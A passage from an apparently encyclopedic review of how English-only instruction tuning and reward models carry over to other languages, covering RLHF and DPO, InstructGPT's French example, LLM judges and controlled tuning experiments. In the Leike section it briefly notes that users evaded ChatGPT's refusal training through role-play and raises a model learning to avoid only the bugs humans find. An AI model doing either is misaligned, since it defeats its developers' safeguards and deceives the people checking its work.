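# Cross-lingual transfer of English-only instruction tuning and reward models

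## How models are tuned, and what cross-lingual transfer means

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a language model applies what it learned from data in one language to another language. Chat assistants are the best-known example. Developers have tuned many of them almost entirely on English instructions and English human preferences, but these models also follow instructions, and often refuse harmful requests, in languages that made up little or none of the tuning data. The size of the effect differs between stages of tuning, so the stages and their formulas come first.

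### From base model to assistant

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Its developers feed it web pages, books and code, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with four more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. *Post-training* is all the training after this stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the recipe used to build InstructGPT at OpenAI, which became the common one.

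It begins with *instruction tuning*. Annotators, or another language model, supply pairs of an instruction x and a good response y, and training lowers the loss

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. Written out, this is a sum over the response's tokens, each predicted from the instruction and the tokens before it. So the objective is still next-token prediction, only on hand-picked text. If every pair is in English, the loss has no term for what the model should do with an instruction in Swahili. Any change there is a side effect.

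Good responses are slow to write, and people find it easier to compare two responses than to compose one. Labellers therefore rank several responses to the same prompt (four to nine at a time for InstructGPT), and each pair in the ranking yields a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred one y_l. A *reward model* learns from these pairs. It is usually the tuned model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, links scores to choices: people prefer y_w with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means 73 percent, a lead of 3 means 95 percent. Training minimises

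−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a Hindi prompt does not change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A reward model can rank Hindi responses perfectly and still score them on a different scale from English ones. Disagreement among people also limits its accuracy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted those choices at about the same rate.

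The last stage turns the scores into behaviour. In reinforcement learning the model, now written π, produces responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ]

Both averages are over the model's own responses, and π_SFT is the model after instruction tuning. The subtracted term penalizes π for moving away from π_SFT, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Without it, π would either produce text unlike anything the labellers compared, where a high score no longer means a good response, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

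*Best-of-n* gets some of the same benefit with no further training. It samples n responses from the supervised model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. It can only choose among responses the supervised model can already write. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) used reward models from one language to steer models in another, and found that best-of-n depended more on the quality of the supervised model than reinforcement learning did.

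*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. They start from a known result: for any reward r, the model that maximises the penalised objective above is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model (normally the supervised one) and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

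r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, as it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the pairwise loss leaves something that a developer can minimise directly on a file of comparisons:

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

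The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the *implicit reward*. It measures how much more likely tuning has made a response, so a DPO-tuned model can also serve as a reward model. The same calculation can be applied to responses in any language, including languages absent from the training comparisons.

The two approaches depend on different kinds of transfer. In reinforcement learning or best-of-n, a reward model trained on English can score responses to Turkish prompts, so its ability to score responses has to carry over to Turkish. DPO on English comparisons uses no Turkish text, so the change in the tuned model's behaviour has to carry over instead.

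### Why an English base model can handle other languages

All of this depends on the base model being able to process Turkish. A model is *English-centric* if English makes up about 90 percent or more of its pretraining text. The usual example is Meta's Llama 2 (2023), whose pretraining text is 89.70 percent English according to *MEXA* (2024). Much of the remainder is text with no identified language, some of it program code. *All Languages Matter* (2023) lists German at 0.17 percent and French at 0.16 percent. For the older GPT-3, it lists English at 92.65 percent and French at 1.82 percent.

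A language is *high-resource* if it has a lot of text in the pretraining data and *low-resource* if it has little, regardless of how many people speak it. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers but makes up less than 0.01 percent of GPT-3's training text.

Even a small share of non-English text in a very large English corpus amounts to a lot of text. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over six corpora that developers had treated as English, and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. Web crawls had the most, even after automatic filtering. They read 200 flagged lines per corpus by hand and found that most were entirely in another language, while a few paired English with its translation. They then tested English models in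 about fifty languages. The more text of a language RoBERTa's corpus contained, the better the model labelled parts of speech in that language (a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.67). The link was much weaker for BERT and T5. They attributed this to vocabularies that turn many non-Latin characters into an "unknown" symbol. They did not retrain a model on verified English-only text, which would have settled whether the non-English text explains the models' cross-lingual abilities, and they doubted that anyone could clean a web-scale corpus that thoroughly.

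The language mix of newer models' training data is harder to determine. Meta classed 8 percent of Llama 3.1's training data as "multilingual", but *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of such disclosures, found no full breakdown by language. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by having each model generate 100,000 random sequences and counting how often each language appears. By that estimate, widely used open-weight models still lean heavily towards English. The method assumes that the languages a model generates reflect those in its training data.

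### Zero-shot transfer in multilingual BERT

Training a model in one language and testing it in another is older than chat assistants. In 2018 Google released multilingual BERT, a text encoder pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, with no translated sentence pairs and no marker for the input language. Developers added a small output layer and trained the whole model for one task, such as marking the names in a sentence. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained it to tag names in English and then tested it on other languages with no further training. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.7 in English, 77.4 in Dutch, 73.6 in Spanish and 69.7 in German. When trained on German instead, it scored 82.0 in German.

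This is *zero-shot cross-lingual transfer*, a gain in a *target language* from training on task examples only in a *source language*, most often English. "Zero-shot" means that training included no task examples in the target language. Blevins and Zettlemoyer object to the term because pretraining may still have included text in that language.

Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, ran a broader test covering five tasks and 39 languages. Their results for sorting news stories into four topics show the usual pattern. The model trained on English scored 94.2 percent in English, and its scores in other languages were as follows.

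| Test language | Trained on English (%) | Trained on the test language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 80.2 | 93.3 |
| Chinese | 76.9 | 89.3 |
| Russian | 73.7 | 87.5 |
| Spanish | 72.6 | 95.7 |
| French | 72.6 | 93.4 |
| Italian | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Japanese | 56.5 | 88.4 |

Every figure in the middle column is far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing but well below what training on data in the target language would have achieved.

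Shared vocabulary explains only part of this. When Pires and colleagues trained multilingual BERT to tag parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, it labelled 91 percent of Hindi words correctly, though Hindi uses Devanagari. The English-only BERT scored close to zero at tagging names across scripts. But multilingual BERT scored only 49 percent on parts of speech when transferring from English to Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspected word order, since the accuracy of models trained on subject-verb-object languages fell from 82 percent on languages of that type to 67 percent on languages that put the verb last. Yet models trained on verb-last languages did equally badly on both groups (64 percent), so word order cannot be the full explanation. Pretraining text clearly mattered too. On sentences mixing Hindi and English, a model trained on the two languages separately scored 87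 percent when the Hindi was in its own script and 50 percent when the same Hindi was in Latin letters, a form that was rare in the pretraining text.

A topic classifier can use the same labels for every language, but an assistant has to write in the target language. Even if it interprets a Korean request perfectly, it may reply in English. Researchers therefore often report a measure of quality along with *response-language agreement*, the share of responses written in the language of the request, or in another language if the user asked for one.

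### Grading answers in other languages

Quality is harder to measure, since an open-ended request has no single right answer. Most studies report a *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers one model's response to another's, with 50 percent meaning no difference. Others score each response alone, say from 1 to 5. People who can judge well in twenty languages are expensive, so the judge is usually another language model, an *LLM judge*. These judges have known faults even in English: they favour longer answers and their own, and their verdicts depend on which answer comes first. Careful studies therefore run each comparison in both orders.

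In English and other well-resourced languages, language models used as judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Wu and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2 matched human choices between summaries 65 percent of the time in English and 66 percent in Spanish, while humans matched each other 63 percent of the time in English and 67 percent in Spanish.

Outside that group, the early evidence looked bad. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether five judges, up to GPT-4o, gave matching verdicts on the same content in different languages, using five datasets that covered 25 languages in all. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and was worst in low-resource languages. This figure overstates the problem because every answer in the test was a correct reference answer, and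 kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is very high when nearly all verdicts are "correct". On one dataset, GPT-3.5 accepted 98 percent of the answers and still got a kappa of 0.14.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested newer judges on an equal mix of right and wrong answers. Across 22 languages, GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8 percent of the time. Jev, a much cheaper model that outputs probabilities instead of text, averaged 93.4 percent but fell to 77.5 percent in Yoruba. In low-resource languages, most of its new mistakes were accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English. So for questions with a definite answer, the best judges do almost as well in other languages as in English. The evidence is less clear for open-ended quality. GPT-6.1 picked the response that people had rated higher in 72 percent of pairs, pooled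 over 47 language varieties. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other at about the same rate, so language may not be the reason GPT-6.1 didn't match people's ratings more often.

The loss is clear with weaker judges. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, translated 419 comparisons into Chinese. Even though Chinese is a high-resource language, four inexpensive judges changed 11 to 14 percent of their verdicts and lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges in 15 languages and found that they did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than chance.

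Absolute scores are the least safe to compare across languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges and four reward models grade identical content in 23 languages. The judges' mean scores differed between languages by about half a point on a five-point scale, with lower-resource languages scoring higher. The reward models showed the same bias, which their training loss does not prevent. Most of these evaluators still picked the better of two responses in the same language more than 90 percent of the time. A win rate between two Hindi responses can therefore be sound even where a comparison of average scores in Hindi and English is not.

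A judge comparing answers in different languages may also favour the English one, which matters for English-tuned models because they sometimes answer in English when they should not. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that most judges leaned towards the English answer. In Yin's test, judges shown a good answer in English and in Chinese mostly called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese more often. But Yin allowed ties and used candidates that were translations of each other, whereas Zhou, Luo and colleagues made the judge choose between a right and a wrong answer, in languages that included much weaker ones than Chinese. A judge that favours English would reward a model for answering in English instead of the user's language, and a win rate reported without response-language agreement would not show this.

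Few studies check their LLM judge in the languages where it is most likely to fail. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) covers 33 papers, eight of which made no comparison with human or reference labels. Three of those eight were judging low-resource languages. Other papers checked only in English. Where human scores exist, the judge's agreement with them can be weak. On SSA-MTE, a set of human-scored translations, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports correlations between judges and people of 0.22 to 0.46.

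## The InstructGPT observation

Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on data that was almost entirely English and noticed that the tuned model could also follow instructions in other languages. This observation started much of the debate about cross-lingual transfer in chat assistants. The InstructGPT paper covers it in two paragraphs and one printed example, with no win rates or scores: "We do not track these behaviors quantitatively."

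### The frog story

The example is a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, only continued the text with three more story requests, the last about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT, at the same size, wrote the story. A lost and exhausted frog finds a time machine, arrives on a starry night and sets off through the sloping streets of the ancient city.

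Both outputs are in French, so GPT-3 could evidently write French already. Tuning changed how the model responded to a request. GPT-3 had the same trouble with requests in English, and Ouyang and colleagues found that more careful prompting could get it to do these tasks. They found that tuning similarly improved answers to questions about program code, which were also rare in the tuning data.

The frog story is weak evidence. Ouyang and colleagues did not select among the outputs, but they picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so readers cannot tell how many other French prompts would have failed. The prompt also ends with "en français", an explicit instruction to answer in French, so the example does not show which language the model would have used without it.

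The main text of the InstructGPT paper says the model "often" answered in English when the instruction was in another language, but the caption to the example says "sometimes". The paper gives no count to support either word, so there is no way to tell which is more accurate.

The paper does measure one skill that involves another language, translation from French to English. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at it, and the final version of InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 after a partial fix. Yet InstructGPT could follow French instructions that GPT-3 would usually just have continued. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It argues that tuning used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new.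 The French results fit this explanation better than the idea that tuning improved the model's French.

### How English the training data was

Ouyang and colleagues ran their roughly 110,000 prompts through langid.py, a program that identifies the language of a text, and it classified about 96 percent as English. They suspected that the true share was 99 percent or higher because the program makes mistakes. They list 36 other languages among the remaining prompts, including Spanish, French, Malayalam and Tibetan, but some of these may also be misclassifications.

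One to 4 percent of 110,000 prompts is 1,100 to 4,400. Even 1,100 is a lot, since researchers later found that including 40 non-English examples in an English tuning set substantially improved instruction-following in several languages. French, the language of the frog story, is on the list.

Still, these totals overstate how much people taught the model in other languages. About a third of the prompts were set aside for validation, and the rest were used in three stages of training. The table shows what each stage would have contained if the non-English prompts were spread evenly.

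| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied for each | Non-English prompts at 1 to 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12,725 | A written response | 127 to 509 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of several responses | 332 to 1,328 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing | 311 to 1,246 |

The non-English prompts were probably spread unevenly across the three datasets. The hired labellers, who were mostly English speakers, wrote 89 percent of the prompts for instruction tuning. Customers wrote 80 percent of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. If most of the non-English prompts came from customers, the number of human-written non-English responses could be well below 127.

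Labellers also had instructions to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, though they sometimes put simple requests through a translation service. This may have contributed to the English replies, because a labeller who reads a German request in English translation has little reason to mark down an answer in English. This is only a guess, as Ouyang and colleagues do not discuss it.

Reinforcement learning is another complication because it included Spanish prompts. Nobody wrote or ranked responses to these prompts, but InstructGPT still practised responding in Spanish, and a reward model trained almost entirely on English comparisons scored its responses. Its good behaviour in Spanish may have come partly from the reward model's ability to judge Spanish and partly from a change that English training had already made to InstructGPT.

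Finally, the version that wrote the frog story continued to train on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective,

γ · E[ log π(x) ]

where x is a passage of GPT-3's pretraining text and γ sets the weight of the term. They did this to limit the damage that reinforcement learning did to benchmark scores, including the one for French translation. Some of that text was not in English, so the added passages may have helped to preserve the model's command of other languages, though they were not lessons in following instructions.

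InstructGPT was not a clean test of English-only training, because its training data also included a few hundred or few thousand prompts in other languages. The results don't show how much of the model's behaviour in French came from those prompts rather than from the English examples.

### Why it mattered for alignment

Ouyang and colleagues were interested in other languages mainly as an example of how training generalises to unsupervised tasks. Human supervision of every task a model performs would be prohibitively expensive, so a developer has to hope that what the model learns on supervised tasks carries over to the others. The project's team of about 40 labellers could not have covered 36 languages. If the model still did roughly what users wanted in those languages, alignment methods might be able to produce good behaviour on inputs that nobody had checked. Ouyang and colleagues presented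 this as a possibility and called for research on whether such generalisation improves as models become more capable.

The comparison with tasks too hard for any person to evaluate is useful because anyone who reads German can check whether a German answer is good. But the comparison is limited because GPT-3 had seen a great deal of German text by competent writers, and there may be no such text for a task that is beyond people.

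The announcement was more cautious about languages. It listed the fact that InstructGPT "is trained to follow instructions in English" as a limitation, because this biased the model towards the cultural values of English speakers. The frog story is evidence that the model can follow instructions in a language other than English, but not that it shares the preferences of people who speak that language.

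### Leike's question

Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, later wrote on Twitter that OpenAI still did not know why the model followed instructions in other languages, and that he wished someone would figure it out.

*Is InstructGPT Following Instructions in Other Languages Surprising?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for safety researchers), argued that the result needed little explanation. It compared the model to a system that is taught to drive red cars and can then also drive blue ones. The post appealed to the "natural abstraction" hypothesis, which holds that many different learning systems will settle on the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. The natural concept in this case would be "following instructions" rather than "following instructions in English".

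The post contrasted this with CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to study what a trained agent has learned. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent could reasonably learn either to go for the coin or to go to the end. When researchers move the coin, some agents still run to the end. For a model that already knows Chinese and has learned to follow English instructions, the post's author could see only one reasonable lesson, but wondered whether this was hindsight and whether the opposite result would have seemed just as easy to explain.

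Some replies did not dispute the prediction but objected that it was not an explanation. Leike had said that he did not know why the effect occurred, which is different from saying that it surprised him. Prehistoric hunters, for example, would have expected lightning to start fires without knowing how. Another reply pointed out that nobody had derived the result from the arguments for natural abstractions, so the term might name the effect without explaining it.

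Another objection was that there must be some codes in which a language model cannot follow instructions, so it needed explaining why learning to follow them in English also works for German. The post's author answered that the model was already competent in German, as its ability to translate showed, and that nothing further needed explaining. The objector had not realised how much non-English text was in the model's pretraining data, and largely agreed.

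That exchange shows how the thread had treated two questions as one, and one of the last comments separated them. The first is why GPT-3 can use German or French at all. Pretraining on text in those languages explains most of this, but not how a model connects languages that mostly appear in separate documents. The commenter found this ability "quite mysterious" and thought the effect of tuning followed naturally from it. Even so, it is a separate question why training on English examples changes what the model does with French ones, when nothing in the loss requires it to. One proposal in the thread was that tuning mostly changes parts of the network that all languages share.

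Researchers have to vary or inspect pretraining to study a model's competence in other languages, but they can study the effect of tuning by keeping the base model fixed and changing only the tuning data. The forum post addresses only the effect of tuning, because it takes that competence as given. Within those limits, its prediction is sensible. Competence in German does not guarantee that a model will follow German instructions. GPT-3 was competent in German and mostly did not follow them, but it did not reliably follow English instructions either.

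The claim that there is only one reasonable lesson is harder to defend, because InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. English examples fit the rules "follow instructions and answer in the user's language" and "follow instructions and answer in English" equally well, and the second rule is a reasonable one to learn when nearly all the good examples are in English. The post seems right that a model is unlikely to learn "follow instructions only if they are in English". On the choice of reply language, though, InstructGPT was in much the same position as the CoinRun agent, because its training data was consistent with two different lessons.

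### What Leike and Schulman said later

Leike returned to the case in July 2023, just after OpenAI made him co-lead of a new team working on aligning systems much smarter than people. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he would ask InstructGPT in German for a summary and get a proper summary in English. The model had clearly understood the request. He granted that such transfer was intuitive, since people also generalise across languages, but he wanted to know how it worked inside the model.

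Leike contrasted this with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to refuse to help with crimes. Users could get around the training by asking the model to play a role, so refusal had not carried over to a new framing of the same request, even though instruction-following had carried over to new languages. He did not think anyone knew why. The comparison is loose, because the users who devised those prompts were trying to defeat the training, while people asking for a summary in German were not. But it is some evidence against the view that a model will simply learn the natural concept, since "don't help with crimes" looks about as natural as "follow instructions" and ChatGPT had learned something narrower.

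The answer mattered to Leike's own plans. He told Filan that he had originally hoped to avoid relying on this kind of generalisation by making sure that the tasks people checked were of the same kind as the tasks they did not check. Such generalisation worked poorly in neural networks, and researchers did not understand it well. By 2023 he was asking whether they could understand it well enough to rely on it.

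In August 2023 he raised the German example again on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and asked, "What's going on there?" His larger worry in that interview was that the same training data can fit more than one rule. A model that writes code may learn "don't write bugs" or "don't write bugs that humans find", and its behaviour will look the same for as long as people can check it. A model that answers a German question in English has also learned a slightly different rule from the intended one, but that error is harmless and easy to spot.

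In May 2024, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, called the effect a "well-known phenomenon". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that a model tuned only on English would usually answer Spanish in Spanish and only sometimes in English. That sounds like fewer English replies than the "often" reported in 2022, but he was speaking from general experience with later models and gave no figures.

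Schulman also suggested an explanation. In his view, a base model can imitate all kinds of writers, and tuning makes it settle on one helpful persona, which then behaves sensibly in any language. He had seen models tuned only on text respond reasonably to images too. This explanation accounts for transfer without requiring the model to learn anything new about Spanish. It doesn't clearly predict the reply language, since a helpful persona could also speak only English, and InstructGPT often replied in English to prompts in other languages.

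Neither Leike nor Schulman offered a measurement of this transfer, and InstructGPT's mixed-language data could not have provided a clean one. Getting one required experiments that controlled the language of every tuning example, such as those in Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) and *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024).

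## Instruction tuning on English alone

In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Nadezhda Chirkova and Vassilina Nikoulina of Naver Labs Europe tuned Llama 2 on English instructions only, then gave it the same requests in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. The model mostly answered in the right language and often usefully, but it made more factual mistakes outside English.

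### A controlled test in four languages

Chirkova and Nikoulina's main model was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They trained all its weights on Dolly, a set of 15,000 crowdsourced instructions and answers for tasks such as brainstorming, question answering and creative writing. For the test, they chose 113 instructions, balanced across 25 kinds of task such as writing an email or suggesting a recipe. Fluent speakers corrected machine translations of these instructions. GPT-3.5 graded every response, and native or fluent speakers at the laboratory also graded the responses to 30 of the instructions in each language.

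Each response got a score from 0 to 2 on six criteria. For language, 0 meant the wrong language, 1 meant the right language with occasional words from another, and 2 meant the right language throughout. Responses in the wrong language did not count towards the other five scores, so a low helpfulness score means that even answers in the right language were poor. The human graders scored the main model as follows.

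| Criterion | English | Average of French, Portuguese and Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| Correct language | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| Harmlessness | 2.00 | 1.98 |

The model had clearly learned to answer requests in languages absent from its tuning data. The loss was mainly in accuracy, which Chirkova and Nikoulina consider one of the main reasons for the drop in helpfulness. The model explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in other languages. It also made more mistakes in calculations and had trouble finding rhymes or rewriting sentences, though it could still list synonyms. Some answers were correct but useless. For example, when asked in Russian how to install a window blind, it advised following the instructions that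 came with the blind.

GPT-3.5 also rated the answers less helpful outside English, but the gap was smaller (1.88 in English, 1.72 in the other languages). The scores for individual languages are less reliable because each is based on 30 instructions. Human raters scored French lowest of the three languages for helpfulness, while GPT-3.5 scored it highest. Russian scored lower for fluency (1.59) than French (1.90) or Portuguese (1.93) because the model sometimes invented Russian words. The near-perfect harmlessness scores are weak evidence about refusals, since the requests were ordinary.

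Chirkova and Nikoulina also added constraints to the requests to test whether the model could follow more complicated instructions outside English. The table shows how often it met some of these constraints.

| Added constraint | Request in English (%) | Request in Russian (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a few sentences | 80 | 90 |
| Give a detailed answer | 65 | 75 |
| Answer two linked questions | 93 | 86 |
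| Use markdown formatting | 92 | 100 |
| Format the answer as a web page | 57 | 14 |
| Begin each point with an arrow | 7 | 14 |
| Capitalise the first letter of each word | 7 | 7 |
| Answer in another, named language | 47 | 79 |
| Average of all constraints tested | 62 | 65 |

Some rows are based on little more than a dozen requests, so small differences are not meaningful. Still, except for web pages, the model met about as many constraints in Russian as in English, and most of the constraints it failed in Russian were ones it also failed in English.

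Oddly, the model followed the last constraint less often when the request was in English than when it was in Russian. It complied less than half the time when an English request asked for an answer in French, Portuguese or Russian, but usually complied when a Russian request asked for French, Portuguese or German. A likely reason is that every tuning example paired an English request with an English answer, which would make the tendency to answer in English strongest when the request is in English.

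### What weakens the transfer

Chirkova and Nikoulina then changed the training setup one part at a time. They replaced Dolly with LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen English examples. They used LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. They tried the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Tower-7B, which is the same model further pretrained on a balanced mix of ten languages. Finally, they added machine translations of Dolly in the three test languages. These are the human scores, where "other" is the average of French, Portuguese and Russian.

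| Model and tuning | Helpfulness, English | Helpfulness, other | Correct language, other | Factual accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B, LIMA | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly, LoRA | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 1.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| Tower-7B, Dolly | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.31 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly and translations | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.24 |

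A developer who looked only at English scores would miss most of this. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the best English score in the table but was clearly worse than the 13-billion-parameter version in the other languages.

Training on LIMA hurt performance outside English the most. The dataset was built to show that a thousand good examples are enough, which roughly held for English. In Russian, the helpfulness score fell to 0.68 and the correct-language score to 1.07. Chirkova and Nikoulina got similar results from a cut-down version of Dolly, so the problem was the number of examples, not their content. They describe it as overfitting to English. All their runs lasted 1,000 steps, so smaller datasets were repeated more often, which may have made the overfitting worse. GPT-3.5's evaluation largely missed the failure, giving the LIMA model 1.52 for helpfulness outside English. Chirkova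 and Nikoulina attribute this to GPT-3.5's bias toward long answers, which models learn to write from LIMA.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered nearly as much. With full tuning, a rate of 10⁻⁵ worked for every configuration except LIMA, which overfitted at all three rates tried. At 10⁻⁶ the models learned too little and gave irrelevant answers in some languages. At 10⁻⁴ they began mixing in English words or answering entirely in English. Chirkova and Nikoulina think they saw few wrong-language answers, where earlier work had reported many, because they chose the rate carefully.

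They chose the rate, however, by running automatic checks on answers in the test languages. This means they used French and Russian prompts to help choose which model to keep, even though the training included no French or Russian examples. Someone tuning for a language they cannot test could not choose the rate this way.

None of the changes improved factual accuracy, including the ones that added other languages. This suggests that the base model lacks knowledge in those languages or cannot recall it. Tower-7B wrote more fluently and stayed in the right language more often than the Llama 2 model of the same size. The translated examples also helped the model answer in the right language, but helpfulness fell from 1.35 to 1.09, and it fell in the GPT-3.5 results as well. Thirty instructions per language are too few to be sure, and machine translations may be poor training examples.

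### Earlier evidence from task collections

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, had already found that task abilities learned in English transferred to other languages, in models with far more multilingual pretraining. They tuned BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model pretrained on 46 languages, and mT5, a family of models pretrained on 101, on P3, a collection of English datasets rewritten as instructions. They then tested the models on kinds of tasks not included in the tuning. On sentence completion, where the model picks the more plausible continuation, BLOOM's average score across languages rose by more than 50 percent.

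This result is weaker evidence about assistants than it looks. Untuned BLOOM had scored close to chance, so there was a lot of room to improve. The models only ranked ready-made options by probability and never had to write in the target language. The instructions also stayed in English, and only the text to be judged was in another language.

The language of the instructions mattered for some tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that they had tuned on data in 46 languages but with instructions in English. When asked to decide whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets 33 percent, BLOOMZ scored 53 percent with English instructions and 40 percent with human-translated ones. When the task was to choose the ending of a story, machine-translated instructions lowered its score by less than a point.

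BLOOMZ managed some tasks in languages that its developers had not meant to include. Thai, for example, made up about 0.006 percent of a sample of BLOOM's pretraining text, or perhaps 20 million tokens in the whole corpus. BLOOMZ averaged 46 percent across such languages on the sentence-pair test. Muennighoff and colleagues checked whether it could have reached that score by comparing spellings, and found the differences too small to explain it. But on a two-option test of cause and effect, BLOOMZ scored 54 percent in such languages, barely above chance, compared with 73 percent in languages that BLOOM's developers had deliberately included.

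One study found that multilingual tuning beat English-only tuning, in English as well as in other languages. Its multilingual collection also had more tasks and more varied instructions, which the researchers think explains the improvement in English. The extra tasks may also account for some of the improvement in other languages, so the comparison does not show how much the added languages helped.

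### Transfer between Korean and English

Measuring how much performance is lost in transfer requires a comparison with tuning in the target language. For *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) assembled 51 Korean datasets, with instructions written by specialists, to compare with the 62 English datasets of P3. They tuned mT5 on one collection or the other and tested it on seven kinds of task that they had left out of the training. The average scores were as follows.

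| Tuned on | Korean tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9 | 40.5 |
| English | 46.2 | 56.9 |
| Korean | 51.3 | 48.1 |

The first row is a weak baseline that makes the other two look better than they should. mT5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, and Muennighoff and colleagues considered it unsuitable for testing without tuning. Comparing the English and Korean rows is fairer. The model tuned only on English tasks came within about five points of the Korean-tuned model on Korean tests, while the Korean-tuned model scored about nine points below the English-tuned one on English tests. Korean can therefore also serve as a source language for transfer.

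Much of the remaining gap came from the instructions. When Han and colleagues put English instructions around the Korean text, the English-tuned model's average rose to 51.8, slightly above the Korean-tuned model's. Its sentiment analysis score rose from 49 to 72, but its Korean summaries got worse. Translating the instructions of the English tests into Korean raised the Korean-tuned model's score from 48.1 to 51.4, and rewriting them in the style of its training data raised it to 54.1. So unfamiliar phrasing lowered scores beyond the effect of unfamiliar language.

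For someone who writes to a model in Korean, 46.2 is the relevant figure, because their instructions will be in Korean too. Han and colleagues also warn that the two collections contain different mixes of tasks. For example, the Korean one includes hate speech detection, which probably helps with sentiment analysis. The difference in tasks alone could cause a gap of a few points between languages.

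### Measuring answers in the wrong language

When an assistant replies to a Korean question in English, any user can see the mistake. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) built the standard test for this, the Language Confusion Benchmark, in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. They work at Cohere, whose Command models are among those tested. The benchmark covers 15 languages. It has 2,600 prompts in which the user expects an answer in the language they write in, and another 4,500 in which the user writes in English and asks for an answer in a different language.

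A program called fastText identifies the language of each line, and a response passes only if every line is in the right language. The *line-level pass rate* is the share of responses that pass. This is a strict form of response-language agreement, because a single English paragraph in a Hindi answer makes the response fail.

Stray words need a separate test, because programs identify the language of single words badly. The *word-level pass rate* is

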